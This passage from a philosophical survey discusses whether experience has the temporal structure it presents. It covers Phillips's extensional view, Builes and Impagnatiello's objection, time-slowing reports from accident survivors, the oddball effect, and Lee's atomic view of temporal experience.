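On Phillips's version of the extensional view, the basic facts about experience concern whole stretches of it, each around half a second long. Facts about a particular instant hold only because that instant falls within such a stretch. For example, a batsman might watch a ball travel the length of the pitch in half a second. He doesn't have an experience of the ball's motion within any single instant, because the ball doesn't move within an instant. He may still be experiencing its motion at an instant, because that instant is part of the longer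 experience.

Phillips applies this to the second tap. The instant just after that tap is part of an experience of taps at the wrist in the short trial, and of taps moving up the arm in the full trial. We cannot determine what the person feels at that instant without looking at the surrounding few hundred milliseconds, and we have no reason to expect them to feel the same thing in both trials. Phillips therefore needs neither the long delay nor the forgotten first experience to explain the trials. The experience of the second tap still comes before the experience of the third. Phillips adds that Grush's account might be right about how the brain processes the taps, as long as we don't treat every stage of the processing as an experience.

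*Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) gives a scientific account that also allows such revision. It proposes that in a brain well adapted to its surroundings, the flow of experience matches the sequence of stimuli "well enough", with a short delay and in the right order, though later stimuli can do some editing. Since the order version concerns events as they appear, it is compatible with a good deal of editing, as long as the experience runs in the order that the edited events seem to have.

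A drawback of Phillips's proposal is that it implies that what a person feels now can depend on what happens a moment later. In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello have recently turned this into a precise objection to the view that every basic experience lasts for at least some minimum time, L. They call an experience basic if a person does not have it by virtue of having other experiences. Experiencing a whole song is not basic, because a person does so by virtue of hearing its chords.

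Builes and Impagnatiello ask us to imagine two people in separate rooms, each staring at an identical red wall. The two are physical duplicates until noon. Directly after noon, a bomb destroys the second room, while nothing unusual happens in the first. Builes and Impagnatiello think the person in the second room is clearly conscious at noon. But suppose the person in the first room is conscious at noon only by virtue of an experience that continues past noon. The person in the second room never has that experience, and so would seem not to be conscious at noon. If a random quantum event determines whether the bomb goes off, then at noon there would be an even chance that this person is already conscious, which Builes and Impagnatiello find absurd.

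Builes and Impagnatiello's principle allows some dependence on the future. Suppose one experience lasts from second 0 to second 1 and another from second 0.5 to second 1.5. A person who has both is conscious at second 1 partly by virtue of the later one, but the earlier one would have been enough. The principle rules out only cases in which a person is conscious at a time wholly by virtue of experiences that continue past that time.

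If we rule that out and keep the minimum length, a strange result follows:

1. Suppose you are conscious at time t. Then you have some basic experience that makes you conscious at t and does not extend past t.
2. That experience lasts at least L, so you were already conscious at t − L.
3. The same reasoning applies at t − L, so you were conscious at t − 2L, and so on without end.

You would therefore have been conscious for an infinite time already, without a break even for dreamless sleep. The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which a heap seems to remain a heap each time we remove a grain, and that puzzle depends on the vagueness of "heap". Builes and Impagnatiello answer that L need not be vague, because the argument still works if we choose a length far shorter than any process in the brain. Anyone who believes in a minimum length must then accept that consciousness at a time can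 depend wholly on the future. They say the views of Phillips and Soteriou are in tension with their principle.

Phillips could say that the person in the second room is conscious at noon by virtue of a different experience, one that ends at noon, much as he treats the two trials with the rabbit. Builes and Impagnatiello anticipate this and reply that experience would still depend on later events, because the two people would be having different experiences before noon and only something after noon could explain the difference. Phillips's answer would also violate a principle they find plausible, that two people who are physically identical throughout a period have the same experiences in that period.

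Suppose, for example, that two people in the rabbit experiment receive the same first two taps, and a random event then determines that only one of them will get taps further up the arm. Just after the second tap, nothing in their bodies or surroundings differs. Phillips must still say that one of them is then feeling the tap at the wrist and the other is feeling it further up. Builes and Impagnatiello compare the implausibility of the first case to that of backwards causation. On Phillips's view, though, the later taps help determine which longer experience the instant belongs to, rather than changing an experience that has already finished.

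Some ordinary facts depend on the future in this harmless way. Builes and Impagnatiello's example is an aeroplane that is now five minutes from take-off. They grant that basic experiences could depend on the future in this way without contradiction, even if consciousness is fundamental. But they find it much more natural to suppose that fundamental consciousness would resemble mass and charge, which plausibly do not depend on the future. They advise defenders of extended experience to treat consciousness as a higher-level biological process like digestion. That seems to me the best course for Phillips. But he then has to accept that how a tap feels now depends on the future just as an aeroplane's time until take-off does, and many people will find that harder to believe about the feeling.

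The objection to the inheritance principle also applies to Lee's atomic view if basic experiences on that view last for some minimum time. Builes and Impagnatiello's solution is that basic experiences are instantaneous and depend only on the person's physical state at that instant. This seems to imply that a duplicate of someone in pain would feel pain even if it existed for only an instant, and would feel pain forever if it were permanently frozen. They avoid both results by supposing that a duplicate's physical state has causal powers that force it to go on changing, so neither case is possible. They admit that a harder problem is that neural firing and everything else in the brain that seems to underlie experience takes time. If basic experiences are instantaneous, the order version either is false, because an instantaneous experience can present a succession it does not contain, or applies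 to no basic experience, because none presents a succession. They leave both options open.

### Changing dots that seem not to change

Phillips mentions a further challenge from an illusion that the psychologists Jordan Suchow and George Alvarez described in *Motion Silences Awareness of Visual Change* (2011). They showed people a ring of dots around a central point. Every dot kept changing in hue, brightness, size or shape, and the changes were obvious while the ring stood still. When the ring began to rotate, the dots seemed to stop changing, although they were changing as fast as before. The changes seemed slower when the ring moved faster. This happened even when people attended to the dots and knew that they were changing. People could still judge correctly what state the dots were in at a given moment.

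In *Silencing the Experience of Change* (2013), the philosopher Sebastian Watzl used the illusion to argue against the idea that experience matches what it presents. Suppose a dot turns from green to blue while the ring rotates. If people see the dot's colour correctly throughout, they experience green first and blue later, so their experience changes even though the dot does not seem to change. Watzl concluded that the changes people experience bear no close relation to the changes in their experience. People do not misjudge the dot's current colour, which counts against the reply that it goes on looking green while the ring turns.

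Phillips replied in *Breaking the Silence* that a counterexample to inheritance must be an experience that presents a temporal property it does not itself have. Failing to see a dot change colour is different from seeing it stay the same. If people merely fail to see the change, their experience can change without presenting any change, as it does when someone glances at the hour hand of a clock before and after lunch. The dots would threaten the principle only if people saw them as constant in colour while their experience of that colour varied.

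It is hard to tell from the reports which of these happens, because "The dots seemed to stop changing" could describe either. Phillips's reply fits less well at moderate speeds, where people do see the dots changing, but more slowly than the dots are really changing. He would have to find some sense in which their experience also changes slowly. But this problem concerns rates, and no one in the experiment sees blue before green while having the experiences in the opposite order. Silencing therefore doesn't count against the order version, even if Watzl is right about matching in general.

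### Two events in no particular order

People can sometimes tell that two events were not simultaneous without being able to tell which came first. In *Perceived Order in Different Sense Modalities* (1961), Ira Hirsh and Carl Sherrick reported that practised observers needed a gap of about 20 milliseconds to name the first of two events correctly three times out of four, whether the events were flashes, sounds or touches. But listeners can distinguish two clicks from one at a gap of only about two milliseconds. The longest gap at which two events still seem simultaneous varies from person to person. Viera cites studies in which people with schizophrenia judged events simultaneous at longer gaps than usual, and people with autism did so only at shorter ones.

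These results don't prove that anyone experiences two events as separate but unordered. At the shortest gaps, listeners may notice only that a double click sounds different from a single one. When they guess the order wrongly, they may have experienced a definite but incorrect order. Still, "separate but unordered" is a natural description of what happens at gaps of around ten milliseconds, and it would be rash to insist that every experience of two events as separate also presents one as first.

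Suppose someone experiences A and B as non-simultaneous but doesn't experience either as coming first. According to the inheritance principle, the experiences of A and B are also non-simultaneous. But if two brief experiences occur at different times, one comes first. The person's experiences therefore have an order that they do not present. The principle permits this because it does not require experiences to present every temporal property they have.

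The case is a more serious problem for the cinematic view in Lee's sense. If experience presented an order simply because its parts came in that order, then A would seem to come before B whenever the experience of A came before the experience of B. Someone who holds that view must add that the parts have to be far enough apart in time, and then something besides their order helps determine what the person experiences. Phillips has less trouble with the case, because on his account what experience inherits depends on what the senses can detect in the world, and they may not be able to detect the order of two clicks so close together.

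It does create some difficulty for Phillips's argument from introspection. The person could not say which of the two experiences came first, however carefully they reflected, although on this reading there is a correct answer. Phillips could reply that such a fine order is not part of what the experience is like, so missing it is not a failure of self-knowledge. He could also apply his view of the rabbit and say that the whole half-second stretch determines that the two experiences are separate but not which is earlier. The second reply would give experience exactly the structure it presents, but it would require supposing that two events in a person's life can happen at different times without either happening first.

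## Must an experience last as long as the event it presents?

The inheritance principle is harder to defend for duration than for order, because people often report that an event seemed much longer than it was. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, gives the example of a rock climber who falls, hits the ground a second later, and reports that the fall seemed to last a very long time. Suppose she experienced the one-second fall as lasting ten seconds. The absolute-duration version of the principle then implies that her experience also lasted ten seconds.

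She cannot have begun to experience the fall before it started, so at least nine seconds of the experience must have come after she landed. Phillips thinks this is coherent but not credible. Even if the impact knocked her unconscious at once, she could still have experienced the fall much as she later describes it.

Perhaps experience doesn't present durations in seconds. When we see how wide a table is, we don't see its width in inches rather than centimetres, and the philosopher Christopher Peacocke concludes that experience presents sizes without units. Phillips applies the same idea to time, using the helek, a Hebrew unit of three and a third seconds. The climber's experience might present the fall as having some duration D, without a unit. But if she experiences the fall as ten times longer than it was, D is still ten seconds, or equally three heleks. An experience that lasts for D therefore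 lasts nine seconds longer than the fall.

Comparing the fall with other things the climber perceives doesn't save the principle either. The fall might seem to her ten times as long as the second before it, when she was still on the rock. The relative-duration version then implies that her experience of the fall lasts ten times as long as her experience of that earlier second. If the earlier experience lasted about a second, the experience of the fall lasts about ten. A defender of the principle must deny that the fall seemed so long while it was happening, or find something else for the climber to compare it with.

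### What accident survivors report

In the 1970s, Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti collected accounts from people who had survived life-threatening danger. Among those in their 1977 study who had believed they were about to die, 78 per cent reported that time passed differently, almost always more slowly, and 68 per cent reported faster thoughts. According to Arstila's *Time slows down during accidents* (2012), 59 of the 101 participants had expected to die. Among the other 42, 63 per cent also reported that time slowed down.

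The first two percentages imply that at least 46 per cent of those who expected to die reported both effects. Noyes and Kletti found that people generally described the two together. One driver said, "My mind speeded up. Time seemed drawn out", and that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. The geologist Albert Heim had gathered similar accounts from climbers in 1892, and wrote that mental activity rose to a hundred times its usual speed or intensity.

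All these people were describing the event from memory. A frightening event may leave an unusually rich memory, which people later take as a sign that the event was long. If that fully explains their reports, the reports don't count against the inheritance principle, because the principle concerns how long the fall seemed at the time.

In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) investigated this question by dropping volunteers from a tower. They reasoned that if time slows down as it does in a slow-motion film, people should be able to see faster changes than usual. They built a wrist-worn display that alternated each digit with its negative image. At slow rates anyone can read the digits, but above a certain rate the two images blend into a uniform field. The researchers measured this threshold for 20 people, then set the display slightly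 too fast for each person to read. The volunteers tried to read it while falling backwards 31 metres into a net, a fall of 2.49 seconds.

The volunteers who fell read the digits no better than people who went through the same procedure on the ground. If their vision had sped up by 36 per cent, they should have scored about 79 per cent. The researchers took the 36 per cent from a separate test with only seven of the volunteers. After watching someone else fall, these seven imagined falling themselves and timed it with a stopwatch, averaging 2.17 seconds. After their own fall, they timed it from memory and averaged 2.96 seconds, which is 36 per cent longer. The first average is about 13 per cent shorter than the actual fall, and the second is about 19 per cent longer.

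Stetson and colleagues concluded that time seems to slow in memory, not in perception. But neither stopwatch estimate measures how long the fall seemed while it was happening, so their conclusion depends on the display results. It follows from those results only if an event cannot seem longer unless people also see changes more finely. Phillips rejects that assumption, and Lee, who disagrees with him about inheritance, also doubts it.

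Arstila adds that the stopwatch test measures judged duration, while survivors describe the world moving in slow motion. The two effects also differ greatly in size. A few seconds that feel like five minutes have expanded about a hundredfold, although Arstila doesn't take such figures literally. Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* cites experiments in which people's sense of how quickly time passed was unrelated to their estimates of how long sounds of up to half a minute lasted. A stopwatch estimate may therefore reveal little about felt duration.

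In 1961 Jonas Langer, Seymour Wapner and Heinz Werner tested people while they were in apparent danger. They moved them towards or away from a precipice and asked them to judge when five seconds had passed. People moving towards the edge thought the time was up after 3.37 seconds, and people moving away from it after 4.22. A rich memory of the event cannot easily explain this difference, because people made the judgement while the event was happening. But the experiment still measured people's judgement of time rather than how long the experience lasted, and the two results differ by only about a fifth.

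Fear doesn't have a consistent effect on judgements of time. According to the review *The mind's clock in sport*, the more fear novice skydivers reported, the longer they later thought the jump had lasted, while those who reported more excitement thought it shorter. But another study, *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*, found that fear made no difference.

Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger* describes a poll of 280 cases of apparent slowing. Of those polled, 87 per cent thought the slowing was real and happened at the time, and fewer than 3 per cent thought it was an illusion. Their confidence is weak evidence, because a distorted memory could be just as convincing. Still, no experiment has shown that the slowing happens only in memory, so a defender of inheritance needs to explain how the climber's fall could have seemed long to her as it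 happened.

### Measuring a fall against thought

Phillips starts from the fact that people who are awake think, imagine and remember as well as perceive, and that all of this takes time. A person can therefore be aware of how long an event lasts compared with other events and with their own thinking. Phillips proposes that experience presents durations only in these relative ways.

Suppose, to use round numbers, that the climber normally has four thoughts a second, and that danger raises this to forty. The account then runs as follows:

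1. Forty thoughts pass through her mind between the start of the fall and the landing.
2. Her experience presents the fall as lasting as long as those forty thoughts. It does not present the fall as lasting ten seconds, or as having any other absolute duration.
3. The inheritance principle therefore requires her experience of the fall to last as long as the forty thoughts.
4. The forty thoughts took one second, so her experience took one second and ended when she hit the ground.

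On this account, the climber's experience is not an illusion, because the fall did last as long as forty thoughts. She is mistaken only if she judges that it took ten seconds, and the inheritance principle does not apply to judgements.

Phillips explains that judgement by appealing to memory. People have learned roughly how much thinking they do in a second and how much happens around them in that time. Normally they can use either to estimate how long something took and get the same answer, but in an accident the two estimates differ. If the climber assumes that she is thinking at her usual rate, her forty thoughts must have taken ten seconds, so the world seems to have slowed down. If she assumes that the world is moving at its usual rate, she has had forty thoughts in one second, so her mind seems to have sped up. Both descriptions come naturally, though on reflection she will accept the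 second.

This explains why survivors report almost together that the world slowed down and that their thoughts sped up. Phillips argues that a theory of absolute durations has trouble with these reports. On that theory, people who experienced the world as slowed down should say that they were thinking at their normal rate, and people who experienced their thoughts as sped up should say that the world moved at its normal rate. An opponent could answer that danger speeds up an internal clock, which makes everything seem longer, and speeds up thinking even more than the clock. That would produce both reports, but it requires two changes, while Phillips's explanation requires only one.

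The relative account also fits the result from the tower. If danger speeds up thinking but not vision, people in danger should not become better at reading a flickering display. In *Slow time perception can be learned*, Buckley (2014) lists four explanations of slowed time: the senses record more, the brain samples more of what they record, the brain processes it faster, or memory stores more. Buckley says that Phillips and Arstila both reject the first and last and favour faster processing.

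The account cannot make the most dramatic reports literally true. People speak at about four words a second, and Phillips (2012), in *Attention to the Passage of Time*, uses this figure as a guide to the pace of inner speech. For a few seconds to seem like five minutes, inner speech would have to reach about four hundred words a second. Thoughts can also consist of images, which may come faster than words, but such reports are more likely to be exaggerations. The 36 per cent increase in the tower experiment would require only five or six words a second.

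### Why thought and not perceived change

Phillips argues that the experiments mostly count against the idea that people measure time by the changes they perceive around them. In one, people watched a beaker of liquid on an electric burner for 270 seconds, knowing they would have to estimate the time. The period seemed shorter when the liquid boiled in the last 30 seconds than when nothing happened. If people measured time by perceived change, the boiling should have made the period seem longer.

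Other experiments ask people to keep track of time while they do something else. When the other task is mental arithmetic, they do worse at both. When it is following a moving target by hand, only their timing gets worse. Phillips concludes that keeping time uses some of the same mental resources as thinking. On his view, someone who "pays attention to time" during a dull wait is simply thinking more, which makes the wait seem longer.

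Most psychologists explain variations in timing with an internal clock. In the standard model, a pacemaker in the brain gives off pulses, a counter collects them during an event, and the brain compares the total with a stored record of how many pulses usually go with a given duration, such as one second. Anything that speeds up the pacemaker makes events seem longer. Hudson Hoagland found in the 1930s that fever has this effect, when he tested his wife while she was ill. Stimulant drugs and trains of rapid clicks also make events seem longer.

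Phillips suggests that thinking may serve as the pacemaker. Stimulants increase alertness, and in a 2011 experiment by Luke Jones and colleagues, clicks made people faster at arithmetic. White noise did not, and it doesn't affect judgements of duration either. These findings support the suggestion but don't settle it, because a stimulant or a train of clicks might speed up both thinking and a separate clock.

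Phillips also thinks his account better explains why slowed time would be useful. Some psychologists say it helps people escape from danger. Thinking faster helps when a tiger is charging at you, because you can consider more ways to escape before it arrives. An illusion that the tiger is running slowly gives you no extra time. On Phillips's account, the tiger's apparent slowing is a by-product of faster thinking.

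One objection to using thought as a measure goes back to Thomas Reid, who pointed out that our thoughts come slowly at some times and quickly at others. If we measured all durations by thought, it seems that we could never notice this. Phillips replies that we measure thoughts against events in the world, just as we measure those events against our thoughts. He accepts the consequence that a person who perceived nothing, and did not even hallucinate, could not tell that all their thinking had slowed down. He also accepts that if everything sped up together, including thought, durations would seem the same as before.

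### Flashes, tones and oddballs

The climber's case fits Phillips's view because everything around her seems slow at once. Other illusions concern a single event. A lightning strike lasts about fifty microseconds, but he thinks it may look about as long as a heartbeat sounds. He accepts that this is a real illusion of relative duration, so according to the relative-duration version, seeing the flash must last as long as hearing the heartbeat. This is quite plausible, because the visual system keeps responding for a while after a brief flash ends.

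Sounds and lights raise a harder problem. People tend to judge a sound as longer than a light of the same length, and in 1998 the psychologist John Wearden and colleagues proposed that this happens because the internal clock runs faster for sounds. Suppose a tone and a light start and stop together, and the tone seems longer. The same thoughts accompany both, so a comparison with thinking cannot explain the difference. If the tone really is presented as longer, the relative-duration version implies that the experience of hearing it lasts longer than the experience of seeing the light. That could be true if the hearing starts sooner or ends later, but the principle's defenders would have to support that claim.

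The best-developed argument of this kind comes from the oddball effect. In a version that Phillips takes from a 2004 study by Peter Tse and colleagues, people watch a series of black circles, each shown for 1,050 milliseconds, with gaps of about the same length between them. One circle, the oddball, is red, and people say whether it appeared to last longer or shorter than the black ones. When the red circle lasts 800 milliseconds, they give each answer half the time, so psychologists say that 800 milliseconds of red seem as long as 1,050 of black. In general, an oddball seems to last as long as repeated stimuli that are 20 to 50 per cent longer.

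In a 2009 doctoral thesis quoted by Phillips, Lee used the effect to argue against the inheritance principle. On that principle, if the red circle seems to last as long as a black one, the experience of it must also last as long, presumably 1,050 milliseconds. But the red circle lasts only 800 milliseconds, so the experience lasts 250 milliseconds longer than the circle, and every later experience must start 250 milliseconds late. Each further red circle would add the same delay, so people would be experiencing the screen a second late after four of them and a minute late after 240. Lee pointed out that enough oddballs could make the delay as long as we liked.

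Phillips replies that this assumes the experience of each black circle lasts as long as the circle. Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman proposed in 2007 that the brain responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, which makes the repetitions seem shorter. The experiences of the black circles might then shrink to 800 milliseconds while the experience of the red one lasts exactly as long as the circle itself, so no delay would build up. Phillips finds a mixture of the two effects tempting, with the experience of the red circle somewhat longer than the circle and the experiences of the black ones somewhat shorter.

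The mixed proposal works arithmetically. Suppose there are nine black circles for every red one. If the experience of each black circle is 25 milliseconds shorter than the circle, and the experience of the red circle is 225 milliseconds longer, then each of the ten experiences lasts 1,025 milliseconds. Together, the nine reductions equal the one extension. The delay between the events on the screen and the experience of them would therefore rise and fall by less than a quarter of a second, without accumulating.

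If instead only the experiences of the black circles shrink, something else must fill the 250 milliseconds saved on each one, because people cannot experience the next circle before it appears. Perhaps the experience of the gap between circles becomes longer. But according to the relative-duration version, the gaps should then seem longer too, which experimenters could test by asking people. A defender could also answer Lee directly by saying that the experience of the gap after a red circle becomes shorter and makes up the lost time. That gap should then seem unusually short.

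Researchers still disagree about what causes the oddball effect. Lin and Shimojo, in *Triple dissociation of duration perception regulating mechanisms*, describe three proposals: attention lengthens the oddball, repetition shortens the other stimuli, or growing anticipation makes the oddball seem to start sooner. The third would also help Phillips's case, because an experience that begins sooner than usual after its stimulus and ends at the usual time lasts longer without delaying anything that follows.

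Fromboluti and McAuley (2020) studied the oddball effect with sounds and proposed that it depends on a window of pitches. Their results conflict with explanations in which the oddball receives extra processing, and with predictive-coding explanations, in which the brain responds less to stimuli it expects. Phillips needs only an explanation that avoids a growing delay, but he can't assume that repetition provides one for every kind of oddball.

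Phillips also questions whether the oddball effect is an illusion. A round coin seen from an angle looks elliptical in some sense, but we can still see that it is round. People asked to match the tilted coin with an ellipse that looked the same would probably choose one that was not a circle, and this wouldn't show that they misperceive the coin. Similarly, attention might make the red circle seem to last as long as the black ones when people compare them, even though they still perceive how long it really lasts. Their experience of it could then last 800 milliseconds, and there would be no delay to explain.

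This answer creates more problems for Phillips than the other. The principle concerns apparent properties, and equal duration seems to be one of them in this experiment. To exclude it, he must distinguish how long an event looks from how long experience presents it as lasting. He acknowledges that this would require a much fuller account of what people mean when they say how something looks. The answer also weakens his argument from introspection. Someone who reflected on the experience of the red circle would probably say, wrongly on this account, that it lasted as long as the experience of a black one. Phillips would do better to rely on the timing of the experiences, where experiments could support him.

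### How much thinking is there in a second?

Phillips measures mental activity by the number of changes in the stream of thought, which he takes to include images and memories. It is often unclear how to count these changes. Picturing a car rolling slowly to a halt, for example, could count as one change or a hundred. Phillips says the lack of a clear way to measure mental activity is a major barrier to testing his view. In his later article he adds that scores on mental tests are not a reliable substitute, because extreme anxiety or mania might speed up people's thoughts while making their answers worse.

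He does discuss an experiment that gives a rough count. In 1976 R. E. Hicks and colleagues had people deal cards for 42 seconds and then estimate how long they had spent. Some dealt the cards into a single pile, some sorted them by colour, and some by suit.

| Task | Cards dealt in 42 seconds | Average estimate of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Single pile | 75 | 53 seconds |
| Sorting by colour | 46 | 43 seconds |
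| Sorting by suit | 35 | 31 seconds |

Harder sorting made the time seem shorter, which may seem odd if thinking makes time seem longer. Phillips answers that sorting is mostly unconscious, and that only the decision about each card enters the stream of thought. Harder sorting produces fewer decisions in the same time, so less happens in consciousness. The estimates differ in the direction this explanation predicts. But if each card had added the same amount of felt time, the people who sorted by colour should have estimated about 33 seconds, not 43. They may have had other thoughts too, but without a separate way to count them, Phillips could explain almost any estimate by appealing to them.

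Thought may also seem too coarse to measure short events. The red and black circles differ by only a quarter of a second. Phillips replies that a quarter of a second is about the length of a word in ordinary speech, and that English speakers produce about six syllables and up to sixteen phonemes a second. If inner speech runs at that pace, its smallest parts last about 62 milliseconds. He admits that treating all thought as inner speech is an extreme simplification. He also leaves open whether thought is our only measure of duration or one among several.

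Mogensen doubts that amounts of thinking have natural units. Human minds may be similar enough for rough comparisons, but the more two minds differ, the harder it is to say which does more thinking. He compares the question with asking whether more electric charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

This problem damages inheritance less than it first appears to. The climber's experience presents her fall as lasting as long as a certain stretch of thought. That is true as long as the fall and the thinking start and stop together, so nobody has to count how much thinking occurred. Phillips needs an amount of thinking only to explain why she then judges that so much thought must have taken ten seconds. He could be wrong about how people form that judgement and still be right that her experience lasted only a second.

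Lee's deeper objection is that the amount of thinking during an event affects how long the event seems only if some mechanism in the brain keeps track of that amount. Thinking takes time, but a person can think without any sense of how long it takes.

Phillips can accept such a mechanism. His account already includes a memory of how much thinking usually occurs in a second, and he agrees that there must be lower-level neural timing mechanisms. He might also say that we need no extra mechanism to be aware of the thoughts themselves, since they are conscious. But having forty conscious thoughts during a fall isn't the same as being aware that the fall lasted as long as those thoughts, just as, in William James's phrase, a succession of feelings is not a feeling of succession.

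Arstila offers a version of the account that may meet Lee's demand better. According to Mogensen, Arstila thinks that people notice their faster thinking indirectly, by finding that they can shift their attention, react and begin new actions more often than usual during the same event. The brain could plausibly keep track of these things. But if it adds up what has happened during the fall, the total is available only at the end, and the state that registers it need not last as long as the fall. The climber's sense of a long fall could then come from a very short experience.

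## Lee's alternative, on which experiences have no temporal parts and no inner length

The climber may experience a long fall in a moment, and Geoffrey Lee thinks everyone who hears a tune or watches a ball in flight does something similar. On Lee's atomic view, an experience of change presents a stretch of time without being spread out over it. Lee defended the view in 2014 in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, which describes temporal experiences as "temporally unstructured atoms". Lee had already applied it to duration in *Subjective Duration*, a publicly archived draft from April 2013, and took up part of the same subject in a chapter published in 2017.

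### Atoms that take time and overlap

On the atomic view, a listener who hears "Hey Jude" has a single experience that presents both words for as long as it lasts, with "Hey" presented as earlier than "Jude". This conflicts with all three versions of the inheritance principle. The experience of "Hey" doesn't precede the experience of "Jude". The two experiences last equally long, although "Jude" seems longer. And an experience that lasts a tenth of a second could present more than a second of singing.

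Lee can accept that the listener heard "Hey" before the singer reached "Jude", because on the atomic view a stream of consciousness is a series of atoms, and an earlier atom presented "Hey" alone. That atom helped to cause the later one but isn't part of it. A defender of the order version might point to the earlier atom and say that the experience of "Hey" came first. This would make the two orders agree in ordinary cases. But the atomic view allows one atom to present two events in one order and another atom, a moment later, to present them in the opposite order, as the brain revises its estimate of what happened. At least one of those atoms must then present the events in a different order from the one in which the person first experienced them.

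Atoms need not be instantaneous, since the brain processes behind them take time. An atom still has no shorter experiences as parts if the stages of the underlying process are too brief to produce any experience by themselves. Similarly, a heartbeat takes most of a second, but no tenth of a second of it is a heartbeat.

Atoms can also overlap. One might last from 0 to 100 milliseconds and another from 20 to 120, so they overlap for 80 milliseconds. Unlike the overlapping experiences in Foster's theory, Lee's atoms have no parts to share, so they overlap only by occurring at the same time. Lee describes the result as "a kind of messy continuum". The atomic view therefore doesn't imply that experience is a row of separate frames, and evidence that experience has no gaps would not refute it.

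### The argument from trace integration

Lee argues for the view mainly from how the brain processes information about time. When a ball crosses someone's field of view, it stimulates one part of the retina and then another, so at first the timing of the brain's input matches the timing of the event. According to Lee, models of time perception take such input, compare or combine its successive stages, and produce a representation that carries the information all at once. Lee calls this trace integration. One example is Alan Johnston's model of motion perception, which Phillips describes in a survey of the field. It calculates motion over a region of space and a period of time, but assigns the motion to a single point and instant.

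Suppose someone sees lightning and then hears thunder. By the time the thunder arrives, the brain's first response to the flash is over. It can affect what the person now says or does only through some trace it has left. The brain must combine this trace with its response to the thunder to produce a state that represents the thunder as following the flash. *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* quotes Lee's 2014 version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

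1. The brain must integrate traces before information about time can guide speech, high-level control of movement, or general reasoning.
2. Unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, we should assume that what people experience can guide these things.
3. We should therefore assume that experiences of time rest on the output of trace integration.
4. This output represents all the parts of its content at the same time, or over the same interval.
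5. If two experiences rest on brain processes with the same timing, the experiences have the same timing.
6. So the experience of the earlier event and the experience of the later event have the same timing.
7. So experiences of time are atomic.

The fourth step allows the representation to last longer than an instant. Lee follows the neuroscientists Michael Mauk and Dean Buonomano, who think the brain converts patterns in time into patterns of another kind, such as which neurons in a group are active or how fast they fire. Such a pattern can persist for a while, but it represents both the flash and the thunder the whole time it lasts.

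The third step is the easiest to resist. The first two premises imply that the content of an experience reaches speech through an integrated representation, but they leave open whether the experience rests on that representation or on the extended process it summarises. Carlos Montemayor, whose view Phillips's survey also describes, combines the theories in this way, giving a retentional account of early, unconscious processing and an extensional account of consciousness. Lee could reply that until the brain has combined the two responses, nothing in it registers that the thunder came second. This would restate James's slogan about feelings of succession in terms of causes, and an extensional theorist could answer, as Stern did, that an extended act can be an awareness of its parts together.

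Phillips could also question the fifth premise, since he thinks we can infer the timing of experience from the timing of neural events only with a further theory. Lee's premise is such a theory, and it is plausible if experiences take their timing from the brain processes they depend on. But an opponent who treats an experience as a half-second process can accept the premise and still disagree about which brain process to time.

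In *Consciousness time and memory*, Phillips suggests that Husserl's version of the retentional model threatens the usual distinction between retentional and extensional models. He says the real disagreement is over whether the temporal structure of experience helps to explain our awareness of time. If so, evidence that the brain keeps traces of the recent past doesn't by itself favour Lee. Phillips also notes that Husserl thought a person could retain only what they had already experienced, which many recent retentionalists deny. Lee's argument seems to conflict with Husserl's view too, because if the right integrated state is enough, a person could experience thunder as following a flash without having experienced the flash when it happened.

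### Tones that match and flashes that do not

Viera accepts that the brain integrates traces but denies that this proves the atomic view. On Viera's fragmentary model, the brain has several ways of perceiving time, and experience matches what it presents in some of them but not in others. If the model is right, the extensional and atomic views are both false as general theories.

Evidence for separate mechanisms comes from cases in which one timing ability is impaired and another is not. The drugs haloperidol and midazolam both make people worse at distinguishing durations of about a second, but only haloperidol has this effect at about 50 milliseconds. Psilocybin severely impairs perception of durations longer than about two seconds and seems not to affect shorter ones. Magnetic stimulation of one area at the front of the brain disrupts timing over seconds, while stimulation of the cerebellum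 disrupts timing over milliseconds. When people move their eyes quickly from one point to another, visual events seem shorter, but sounds do not. Viera looked for people who had lost all ability to perceive time and found none.

Viera's example of matching is a tone that lasts 80 milliseconds. According to a theory that Buonomano and colleagues have developed, the brain doesn't need a separate clock to time it. The start of the tone sets off a changing pattern of activity in a network of neurons, and the pattern at any moment carries information about how much time has passed since the tone began. Similarly, someone who knew enough about a pebble and the pond it fell into could work out from the ripples how long ago it fell.

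The theory predicts that an earlier sound should interfere with timing, because it changes the state of the brain's neural networks before the next sound arrives. Uma Karmarkar and Buonomano tested this in 2007 by playing a tone before the tone people had to judge. People judged very short tones less accurately when the delay between the two sounds varied than when it was fixed. The effect disappeared for tones longer than about 300 milliseconds, which suggests that the brain times longer tones differently.

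If the theory is right, the network passes through a state that represents a tone of 50 milliseconds, then one that represents 60, then 70, then 80. Viera argues that these states are parts of the process that realises the experience, and that they stand in the same temporal relations as the durations they represent. Lee considered only the final state, but an atomist who admits that experiences take time has to consider the whole process.

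The example supports inheritance less firmly than Viera suggests. Lee could say that the earlier states cause the experience of an 80-millisecond tone without being parts of it, or that they are too brief to be experiences. Even if the whole process lasts as long as the tone, the state that represents 70 milliseconds of sound doesn't itself last 70 milliseconds, because the network soon moves on to the next state. Whether the experience lasts as long as what it presents therefore depends on whether "the experience" means the whole process or one phase of it, as with Husserl's account of hearing a tune.

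The example against matching concerns the order of events that people perceive through different senses. In the experiments Viera describes, a person repeatedly presses a button and sees a flash after a short delay. The brain adapts, so the flash seems to come sooner after the press than it does. If the experimenters then remove or shorten the delay, the flash can seem to come before the press.

Ming Bo Cai and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this in 2012. In their model, some neurons respond most strongly when one signal trails another by 10 milliseconds, others when it trails by 20, and others when the order is reversed. Two other groups add up these responses, one for "press first" and one for "flash first", and their relative activity indicates the order and the gap. When the neurons adapt, the same two signals with the same timing produce a different balance of activity, and so a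 different apparent order. As with Susan's coloured lamps, no part of the mechanism has to represent the flash before another part represents the press.

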